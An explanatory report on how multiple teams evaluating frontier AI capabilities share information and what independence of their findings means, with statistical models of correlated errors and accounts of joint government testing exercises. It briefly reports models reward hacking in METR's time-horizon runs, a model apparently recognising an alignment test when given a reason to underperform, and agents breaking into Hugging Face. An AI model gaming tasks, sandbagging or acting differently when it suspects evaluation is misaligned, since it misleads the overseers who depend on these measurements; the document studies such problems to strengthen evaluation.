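# Information sharing and independence of findings when several teams evaluate an AI model's capabilities

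## How do several teams come to evaluate one AI model?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests on their own models to help decide whether to release them and with what restrictions. Government institutes and outside organisations often also test the same model, many of them in the few weeks before release, and several may then publish findings about it.

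A developer may want to know whether its new model could break into a company's computer network. An evaluation team builds a practice network, hides a file on one of the machines and asks the model to fetch it. The model only produces text, so the team connects it to a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools (here, a command line) and records its answers. How far the model gets depends a good deal on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort a team uses to bring out its best performance. A model that fails after ten minutes with a bare prompt might succeed given a day and better tools. The result helps show whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. If the model takes over the practice network unaided, the developer may have to make it refuse hacking requests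 from the general public.

### The choices inside an evaluation

Two competent teams can test the same model and get different figures because each makes a series of choices. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (2026), draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, divides the work into three areas: setting objectives and picking benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The work can be divided further into six stages.

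A team starts by deciding what to measure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes finding the most a model can do from comparing two models under equal conditions. The team should use the strongest harness it can credibly build when it wants to find the most a model can do. For a comparison, it should fix the harness choices in advance, even though a standard harness may lack a feature that one of the models needs. The team must also decide which ability creates the danger. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, a quiz about pathogens may measure skill at making a biological weapon or only a good grasp of microbiology.

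Other teams can easily rerun public tasks, but the answers may have been in the model's training data. Private tasks reduce that risk. A missing file or an unfair marking rule can also make a task unsolvable, which makes the model look weaker than it is.

Elicitation can change a result substantially. In a simulated network attack, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised the model's allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. According to OpenAI, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest allowance, so even the higher score was only a lower bound on the model's capability.

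Scoring leaves room for judgement too. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the marking instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A team that was more lenient about reward hacking could have published the higher figure from the same runs.

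Even an agreed score needs interpretation. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). If a developer had set a threshold at 16 hours, that result would not show whether the model had crossed it. A team can also report accuracy on the questions it asked, or estimate accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST treats these as separate quantities that need separate calculations, according to *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026).

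Sometimes a good result is hard to interpret. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, against none in the comparison samples. One evaluator could find the correct answers reassuring, while another could suspect that the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

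Finally, the team decides what to report. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state the claim they tested, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and their checks for distorted results. But according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the "system cards" that companies publish with new models often give little detail about how the results in them were obtained.

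Information can pass between teams at every stage:

| Stage | What one team could pass to another |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to measure | The threat it has in mind, and the skills it thinks an attacker would lack |
| Choosing tasks | The tasks themselves, or a list of broken ones |
| Elicitation | Harness code, prompts, token budgets, advice on what helps this model |
| Scoring | Marking rules, records of runs, the successes it struck out and why |
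| Interpretation | An estimate with its error range, or a verdict on the threshold |
| Reporting | A draft, or comments on the other team's draft |

Some information sharing already happens, mostly from the developer to outside teams. OpenAI gives outside teams guidance on how to get the most out of its models. It asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, and it has let METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5. This probably helps outside teams avoid some failures, but it also means that several of them set up the model with advice from the company whose product they are testing.

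Some items in the table, such as a repaired harness, help a second team run its own test, while others, such as a verdict, reveal another team's answer.

### The teams, and what each can see

The developer's own team knows the model best because it can draw on the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training data and the engineers who built the model. Outside teams have not had quite the same access, and what they get varies a lot.

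Government institutes mostly evaluate models at the developer's invitation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under its agreement, CAISI has tested OpenAI's models for cyber and chemical-biological capabilities, and it had early access to at least one product. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that welcomed the draft, draft rules would let the European Commission demand access to weights, hosting infrastructure and whatever a provider's own employees can use.

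Governments also test models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) consists of nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026 it finished its first best-practice guide, which UK AISI (2026) says is meant to support outside evaluators. Members' roles in joint tests vary widely. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documented role of every member institute in three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but the paper found no record of it running a model.

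The nonprofit evaluators include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which specialises in biology. The commercial ones include Scale AI, a data company, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a deal, announced in 2025, under which a developer could have its model tested once and, if it wished, share the results with institutes around the world, which would not need to run the test again. Rival developers can also act as evaluators. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models.

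The field is small (NPR quotes an estimate of a few dozen organisations), and its people know each other. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre it shares with staff of AI companies, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company staff. Teams may hear a fair amount about each other's work even if they never meet formally.

### Why a developer or regulator wants a second team

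The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons, and the choice among them settles much of what the second team has to know.

One reason is to confirm the developer's findings. Outsiders check whether its tests were sound and whether its conclusions follow. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research, another team might rerun the same tests, which requires the original prompts, the marking rules and a near-identical version of the model. Such reruns reveal problems such as errors in how the first team implemented its procedure and scores that shift with small changes in wording. Reviewers who examine the developer's whole argument need more than these materials, and the Forum recommends that they stay in dialogue with the developer while they work.

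A developer may instead want to know whether a different method would lead to the same conclusion, which the Forum calls robustness. The assessors then choose their own tests. They need good access to the model, and perhaps some help with elicitation, but they don't obviously need to know the developer's answer. The remaining reason is that the developer lacks expertise or capacity, as when a company without enough biologists brings some in to design a test.

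A team cannot replicate work it has never seen, and a team that has already adopted the developer's methods is less able to offer an alternative. Any rule about what teams may tell each other therefore has to start from the second team's purpose.

### Where things stood in late 2026

For most of this history, outside evaluators came in at a developer's invitation and on its terms. Pressure for stronger outside evaluation grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). Anthropic chose Accenture, which, NPR noted, already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's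 tools to businesses. At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo looks at whether models covertly work against their developers, and METR looks at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training. Most of this work concerns models' tendencies more than their capabilities, but it sets a precedent for all kinds of access.

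Critics thought the access fell well short of what OpenAI had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams, and that it set different terms for each group. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted the founder of a safety research group, who complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered the partners credible and the work valuable, but said the work does not meet the commitment that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,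 made in September.

Evaluators also often have little time. SecureBio agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its public release but got four, so it narrowed its assessment. NPR quotes an evaluator who says outside teams often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR said that some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions about risk were missing from the public version. Other teams therefore cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

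The nearest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. Adan and colleagues summarise what it asks for:

- access that at least allows open-ended queries to the model, and ideally reaches its internals
- enough computing power for exploratory testing
- enough time (at least 20 business days in many cases, according to SecureBio's disclosure)
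- the evaluator's control over scope, methods and the presentation of results

It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes this requirement because the checklist covers only whether staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, not recent jobs or pending offers. One evaluator on the Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so the information was available to readers, but only because METR volunteered it, which is a weak basis for a standard.

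Little of this is required by law yet. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law that from 2028 will require annual independent audits of large developers' catastrophic-risk assessments, and a California law that lets organisations qualify as official verifiers but does not require developers to use one.

Nearly all of these rules and disputes concern an evaluator's relationship with the developer rather than with other evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several organisations and to let them share how their conclusions differ. It does not specify when they should do so. Teams could compare conclusions after each has published, or they could review each other's evidence and reasoning while they can still change their own findings. An early discussion might let one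 team catch another's mistake, but it might also spread the mistake.

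## What does it mean for two teams' findings to be independent?

Whether an early discussion makes two teams' findings less independent depends on what "independent" means. The word has at least four meanings in this area, and two teams can be independent in any one of these senses without being independent in the others.

### Four meanings of the word

The disputes over embedded evaluators are mostly about institutional independence, an evaluator's freedom from control by the developer or by whoever pays or supplies access. AEF-1 consists largely of conditions for it. Adan and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which evaluators must be free to choose methods, interpret results and publish, and must also be able to run and repeat the tests and keep doing so over time.

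Suppose a university group takes nothing from the developer. It reads a government institute's finding that a model has crossed a threshold, runs out of time to do its own tests, and publishes the same finding. Nobody controls the group, but its finding is not independent of the institute's. The group saw the institute's work before reporting, weighed no evidence, and is wrong whenever the institute is wrong.

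Teams are separate if they do not see each other's work before they report. A developer could put two of its own teams in different buildings and forbid them to talk, but give both the same harness and a rule that any score above 70% counts as a crossing. The teams would be completely separate, but the company would still control both, a fault in the harness would distort both results, and the rule would leave neither team anything to judge.

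Error independence means that, given the truth, knowing one team's error doesn't help us predict another's. Teams can have this without any other kind of independence, as a somewhat artificial example shows. Two teams employed by the developer each draw a fresh random sample from a very large pool of sound tasks. They see each other's scores as they come in, and they use a fixed formula to produce the report, so neither team exercises any judgement. If the model's true success rate is 60% and one team reports 64% because it happened to draw easy tasks, we still can't tell whether the other team's draw was lucky too.

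A team exercises independent judgement when it weighs the evidence for itself, whoever supplied that evidence. For example, a second in-house team might read the full records of the first team's test, notice that half of the successes came from a leaked answer file, and reject the first team's verdict. Its judgement is independent even though it works for the developer and has seen the first team's work. But its errors aren't independent of the first team's, because both teams rely on the same runs. If the first team tested a faulty copy of the model and the records don't show it, both teams' findings will be wrong.

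In real exercises, teams can be independent in some ways but not in others. In the 2025 multilingual test that several governments' institutes ran together, Singapore's institute ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform and wrote both the annotation guide and the software that calculated the scores, according to Adan and colleagues. Although the participating institutes answer to different governments, a bug in that software could have affected the results for every language.

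### Errors "given the truth"

Two competent teams that test the same model ought to agree most of the time. If one of them finds that the model can break into a network, the other probably will too, because the model probably can. Nobody should count that agreement against the teams. The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, therefore distinguish unconditional independence, which competent judges rarely have, from independence conditional on the state of the world. For errors, the condition is:

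P(A wrong and B wrong | truth) = P(A wrong | truth) × P(B wrong | truth)

If two teams' findings are independent and each team is wrong 10% of the time whatever the truth is, both should be wrong together 1% of the time. If they are wrong together 8% of the time, something is misleading both of them.

Keeping the teams apart does not guarantee that their findings are independent. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, sunny weather makes every juror a little more lenient, so their verdicts lean the same way even if they never talk to each other. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists shared evidence, shared methods and shared working conditions as common causes. For evaluators, the common cause might be a benchmark with a wrong answer key, or the developer's advice on how to prompt its model.

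Common causes also limit what a larger group can achieve. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a team of doctors who have to use a single test to decide whether a woman is pregnant. The test has given a rare false negative, so adding another doctor to read the same result won't help. In their model, each judge is right with probability p above one half on easy problems, and with probability 1 − p on hard problems, where the evidence is misleading. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the proportion of easy problems, so if 80% are easy, the majority of even a thousand judges can't be right more than 80% of the time.

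### How many teams are four teams worth?

Suppose that n teams each estimate the same quantity, such as a model's time horizon, and a reader averages their estimates. Each estimate is the truth plus an error. The errors are zero on average, each has variance v, and each pair of errors has correlation r. To get the variance of the average, add up all the variances and all the covariances between pairs, then divide by n²:

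variance of the average = [n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v] / n² = v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With independent errors, m teams would produce an average with variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of teams:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Four teams whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent teams. The result comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which remarks that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low". When r is positive, the equivalent number of independent teams cannot exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand teams count as fewer than two.

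The variance of the average can also be written as r × v + (1 − r) × v/n, which explains the ceiling. Adding teams shrinks the second term, which comes from the mistakes each team makes on its own. The first term, r × v, comes from the mistakes teams share and stays the same however many teams join. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes this term as a constant penalty for correlation.

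| Correlation between errors | 2 teams count as | 4 teams count as | 10 teams count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If a regulator with four teams at r = 0.5 hired six more, it would gain the equivalent of about a fifth of an independent team. If it instead got the original four to use different enough methods to bring r down to 0.2, it would gain almost a whole one. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, report a similar result from earlier work by Hogarth, that a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be worth more than one who is only more accurate.

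But a low correlation isn't good in itself. In Broomell and Budescu's model of how experts turn the same information into a judgement, random noise in each expert's work also lowers the correlation between their judgements. Two careless teams could have a very low r because each makes many mistakes of its own. The effective number counts teams of a given quality but doesn't measure how good that quality is.

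The same caution applies when the formula is used on real panels. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied it to language models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten small judges, with an average error correlation of about 0.21, counted as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and counted as 1.4. But the majority vote of those three was right 93.3% of the time on one benchmark, against 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven models that counted as 3.8. The less independent panel was slightly more accurate because its members were much better judges. Hossain and colleagues also found that when mistakes are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even while the majority's decisions become less reliable.

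Correlated errors do the most damage when all the evaluators agree, because a reader who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether they are all right or all wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 will be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the simulation's underlying variables, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5 about once in 66. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports the same problem in a real panel, where nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

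### What a second report adds

Threshold decisions usually need a yes or a no, and for these the value of a second team is easiest to see with Bayes' rule. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% probability that a model has crossed a threshold. A team has an 80% probability of reporting a crossing if the model has crossed the threshold and a 10% probability if it hasn't, so such a report is eight times as likely if the model has crossed it.

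The calculation is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. One report of a crossing multiplies the odds by 8, to 2, which is a probability of 67%. A second, independent report multiplies them by 8 again, to 16, which is a probability of 94%.

Suppose instead that the second team copied its answer from the first. Its report would have matched the first team's whether or not the model had crossed the threshold, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 67%. A reader who mistakes the copy for an independent report will think the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 17 when it is 1 in 3. The philosopher Barnett gives a general rule that if anyone could have predicted with certainty that two or even twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one of them holding it alone.

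Most real second opinions fall somewhere between a copy and a fresh test. For example, a second team might run no tests itself but check the first team's records for leaked answers and broken tasks. Suppose it endorses the report 90% of the time when the crossing is real, and 40% of the time when the report is a false alarm, because it misses the problem. An endorsement multiplies the odds that the crossing is real by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, from 2 to 4.5, which raises the probability from 67% to 82%. The second team was not separated from the first and used the same data, but its endorsement still carries information because it was more likely to object to a false alarm than to a real crossing. If it had withheld endorsements at random, its decisions would have been unpredictable but would have added no information.

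Philosophers have debated roughly this case. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) argued that when experts disagree, a novice should not just count how many are on each side, partly because a believer who depends entirely on someone else adds no support. *When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that counting is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent believers is not true in general. As the reviewer's 82% shows, it would be a mistake to ignore a team merely because it had seen another team's work, if it had a real chance of rejecting that work.

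When separate teams disagree, the disagreement gives the reader a useful warning. If one independent team reports a crossing and the other reports none, the second report multiplies the odds of a crossing by 0.2/0.9, and the probability drops to 31%. If the second team had heard the first verdict and adopted it, the reader would have seen two matching reports and missed the warning.

### Capability tests as searches

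The calculations so far treat each team's result as a measurement, but capability tests often work more like a search. A model that takes over a practice network once, without cheating, can take over that network, but a failure means either that the model lacks the skill or that the team's elicitation fell short.

For a search, the average result can be badly misleading. Suppose four teams measure success rates of 5%, 8%, 10% and 60% on the same tasks, and the 60% holds up under checking. The mean is about 21%, but an attacker who hits on the fourth team's method gets 60%. A developer that wants to know the most its model can do should therefore look at the best valid result. (The average makes more sense for estimating what ordinary users will get.)

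When several teams try to elicit a dangerous capability, the important number is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. Suppose the model has the capability and each of four teams has a 40% chance of finding a way to elicit it. If they search independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13, so the chance that at least one finds it is 87%. If all four follow the same search plan and so succeed or fail together, the chance is 40%, the same as for one team.

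Independence also affects how reassuring it is when no team finds the capability. Suppose again that there is a 20% probability that the model has the capability, and that no team ever claims a success that isn't real. Four independent failures lower that probability to about 3%, but four failures from an identical search lower it only to 13%. The published reports could look the same in both cases.

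Searching teams can still benefit from sharing some information. If a shared fix to the harness raises each team's chance from 40% to 60% and the teams still search in different ways, the group's chance rises from 87% to 97%. But if sharing makes every team try the same approach, the group does better only if each team's own chance rises above 87%. The main concern is therefore how much an exchange narrows the range of methods, and a bug fix probably narrows it much less than advice on which attack to try.

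The validity of the best result matters because, of several results, the best is the most likely to contain an error in the model's favour, such as a leaked answer or an exploited marking rule. Anyone who took the highest figure for GPT-5.4 would have kept the successes that METR rejected. Teams therefore need variety while they search, and close inspection of the winning method afterwards, which requires the winning team to hand over its records.

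### Counting the same evidence twice

Teams that run their own tests can still mislead a reader if they rely on some of the same information. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of financial consultants who base their recommendations on the same dataset. In AI evaluation, the shared information is likely to come from the developer, for example an internal test result that every outside team receives.

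With the same 20% prior, the odds of a crossing start at 0.25. The developer's internal test favours a crossing by a factor of 4. Two outside teams read that result, and each then runs its own test, which favours a crossing by a factor of 3. If the three tests have independent errors, the right calculation counts each test once and gives odds of 0.25 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 9, or a probability of 90%.

But suppose the teams report only their conclusions. Each has combined the developer's test with its own, so each reports odds of 3, or 75%. A reader who treats the two reports as independent will multiply the starting odds by 12 twice and arrive at odds of 36, or 97%. This counts the developer's test twice and puts the chance of a false alarm below 3%, when it should be 10%. A cautious reader who assumes that the reports overlap completely will stop at 75%, which is too low. Readers can't tell from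 the conclusions alone how much the reports overlap.

Formal methods exist for this when the overlap is known. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), for example, gives each of N independent experts the same weight as a lone expert, but gives each of N completely redundant experts only 1/N of that weight. The hard part in practice is finding out how much the evidence overlaps, which readers have to learn from the teams. If a team writes "our own test favours a crossing by 3 to 1, and the rest of our case is the developer's test", the reader can get to 90%. But a team can describe its overlap with another outside team only if it knows what evidence that team used.

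### Does hearing each other make conclusions more independent?

This inquiry began with the claim that teams reach more independent conclusions when they hear each other's evidence and reasoning before reporting than when they assess separately. That sounds paradoxical, and its plausibility depends on what "independent" means.

If independence means separation, teams that hear from each other before they report cannot have independent findings, and no experiment could show otherwise. One can only check whether the teams were in fact separate, by looking at who had access to which files and when.

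Exchanging work has little effect on evaluators' institutional independence, because it doesn't change who pays them or who can cut off their access to the model. It might help slightly, for instance if a team could borrow a working harness from another evaluator and no longer needed the developer's. Evidence that it helps would be that evaluators who exchange work rely less on the developer's help and are more willing to publish findings the developer dislikes.

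The claim looks doubtful for error independence. When people discuss a question, they share their sources, so each source influences more of the conclusions. *Jury Theorems* accepts that this reduces independence in the simple, unconditional sense. It conjectures that deliberation usually makes each person more competent, because everyone has more information, but notes that groups sometimes pass on misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

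Whether the correlation between errors goes up or down depends on which errors the exchange removes or spreads. Split each team's error into a part that both teams share and a private part of its own. The correlation r is then the shared variance divided by the total. With some invented numbers for two teams:

| What the exchange does | Shared variance | Private variance of each team | Correlation between errors | Variance of the two teams' average |
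|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no exchange) | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Each team corrects the other's private mistakes | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| The teams discover a fault that they share | 0.25 | 3 | 0.08 | 1.75 |
| The teams take over each other's mistakes | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 3.5 |

When teams discover a shared fault, their errors become more independent, as the claim says. When they correct each other's private mistakes, their errors become more correlated, yet their average is the most accurate in the table. Adopting each other's mistakes also raises the correlation, but it makes the average worse. A rise in correlation after an exchange therefore can't show by itself whether the exchange did harm. Teams also seem to find it easier to spot each other's private mistakes than the ones they share, so even a good exchange may usually raise the correlation.

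To test this reading, an experimenter has to know the right answers. Agreement between teams doesn't help, because it rises whether they converge on the truth or on a mistake. One could prepare models whose abilities are already known, randomly assign some groups of teams to share evidence and others to work separately, and then compare the teams' accuracy and the correlation of their errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend something similar for AI judges, using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that the judges share. However, correlations take a lot of data to measure. With 30 test models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. Accuracy would be easier to measure, and for most purposes it is what the regulator cares about. For searches, the experimenter should also record how many different methods the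 teams tried and whether anyone found the best one.

The claim that sharing evidence can support independence is most plausible for independent judgement. A team that has seen the other's evidence can look for faults in it, explain why it disagrees, and state what its own tests add, so that readers don't count anything twice. Without that evidence, it can weigh only its own and can't say how far the two cases overlap. Seeing the evidence makes independent judgement possible but doesn't guarantee it. A team that also hears the other's verdict might adopt it out of deference or lack of time, and then justify the borrowed conclusion with reasons of its own.

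An experiment could separate the effect of seeing another team's evidence from the effect of seeing its verdict by varying the two independently. Some teams would receive another team's run records with the verdict those records support, and others would receive the same records with the opposite verdict. If the teams judge for themselves, their conclusions should follow the records and hardly change when the verdict does. The experimenter could also give the finished reports to a reader who knows nothing else, and check whether the probability the reader reaches by combining them is closer to the right one when the teams had seen each other's evidence.

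## What have AI evaluation teams shared with each other so far?

Since late 2024, AI evaluation teams have run a handful of joint exercises, and in most of them they exchanged code, methods or results before publishing. These exercises show what teams are willing to share and at what stage, and one also shows what happened to the scores afterwards. None was designed to test how sharing affected the teams' independence, so they can't settle that question.

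### The November 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B. They belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which wanted to practice joint testing before its first meeting in San Francisco. (The Network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the US institute is now CAISI.) Meta had published the model's weights, so no developer controlled the teams' access. The results mattered little. The Network acknowledged that the benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning that good models already score near the top.

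Technical experts from the three teams met every week, and each team wrote down its choices about prompts and settings so that the others could compare them. But the teams used two different harnesses, Moonshot and Inspect, and each team had its own results before looking at the others' code.

One of the benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three teams first showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples. The scores differed more than one would expect from such similar set-ups. The US team got 96.4%, the UK team 94.8% and the Singapore team 89.9%.

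To find out why, the teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to output parsing, which is how the software extracts the final answer from the model's text, and to the limit on reasoning tokens. A parser can lower a model's score by missing a correct answer in an unexpected format, and a tight token limit can lower it by cutting the model off before it reaches an answer. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

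This exchange almost certainly made the findings more accurate. The three teams' scores averaged 93.7% before it and 95.8% after. It also mattered that the teams ran their own set-ups first. If all three had started with Singapore's original set-up, they would probably all have reported about 90%, and nobody would have had a reason to look for a bug.

However, the teams went looking because their scores disagreed, and this kind of check misses any fault that they all have. A team might also stop debugging as soon as its score matches the others'. That is less of a worry on GSM8K, because anyone can look at the logs and see whether the software marked a correct answer wrong, whatever the other teams got. (The UK's score stayed 1.6 points below the US one. The UK apparently used different worked examples, which might be the reason.)

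The teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer, to see how much prompting affected the results. The score is an F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
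| US | none | yes | detailed, tuned to this test | 82.7 |
| Singapore | 4 | no | basic | 77.5 |
| UK | none | no | basic | 73.3 |

This time the teams had no bug to fix, so they discussed the trade-offs between the prompting methods, reported the spread and left the three scores as they were. That seems right, since the scores measure somewhat different things. The US score is the best estimate of the model's maximum capability, while the UK score is probably closer to what someone gets with a quick, plain prompt. We can't tell from the comparison which part of the US approach helped, because the US team added both the reasoning and the detailed instructions.

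Only the US team ran the remaining benchmark, a set of questions in fourteen languages, and other members then commented on the results. They noticed that the US team had given its worked examples in English even when the question was in another language, and suggested that native speakers could supply better ones. They needed to know how the US team had set up the test to make these comments, but they didn't need results of their own.

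The pilot is good evidence that sharing code and logs can remove simple technical errors. It's weaker evidence about dangerous-capability tests. The pilot's tasks were public, the model had already been released, and no release decision depended on the result, so the teams had little reason to withhold anything. In a test of bioweapons knowledge, the logs might be hazardous to share. The teams also didn't have to agree on whether the model had crossed a threshold, and technical fixes can't settle a dispute about that.

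Afterwards, the members discussed two changes that would have made the comparison cleaner: registering the methods before testing, and agreeing on how to report negative results.

### Two larger exercises in 2025

Tracing differences after the fact takes time, and the Network tried to avoid it in its next exercise, completed in February 2025. Members agreed on all the prompting for the cybersecurity tests before they began. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that this sped up the review and made the results easier to compare across languages.

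It also meant that most tests had only one team running the model. The UK ran both cybersecurity benchmarks, one of which France had written. Japan and South Korea supplied translations, and Japan, the US and Singapore helped with the analysis. Singapore ran all the tests in the other half of the exercise, which examined whether models' safeguards hold up in ten languages. Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the set-up changed the results. Nobody reran the tests in the other eight languages.

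Agreeing on the prompts in advance is a sensible way to compare languages, because otherwise a difference between Japanese and English might only reflect different prompts. But when teams are measuring what a model can do, using the same prompt can hide how much the score depends on it. The nine-point spread on SQuAD2.0 was visible only because the teams had prompted the model differently. If they had all agreed on the UK's prompt, all three would have reported about 73, and their agreement would have looked reassuring.

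The members did contribute their own judgement when they graded the answers. Singapore used an AI model as an automated judge, and then people from each institute reviewed the answers in the languages they knew. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that the reviewers disagreed with the judge on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge had accepted the warning as enough. Because the same judge graded every language, its leniency would have distorted all the results in a similar way, and it was discovered only because people reviewed the answers.

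Reviewers sometimes caught problems in the shared tasks. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers by the laws that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It pointed out that one prompt about copyright made no sense in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016. Reviewers also sometimes disagreed despite using a common grading guide. The French and English reviewers read similar answers to a question about disabling copyright enforcement, but only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

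But the reviewers could see which model had written each answer and what the judge had decided, and Japan's team recommended hiding both in future. Its figures give some reason to worry that seeing the verdicts influenced the reviewers. On one dataset, the team reviewed 400 Japanese answers from each of two models. The reviewers agreed with all 269 of the judge's labels that marked an answer as a refusal or as unacceptable, but changed 218 (41%) of the 531 that marked an answer as acceptable and not a refusal. The judge may have erred only by being too lenient, or the reviewers may have checked its lenient verdicts more carefully than its strict ones. We can't tell which without some reviewers who hadn't seen the verdicts.

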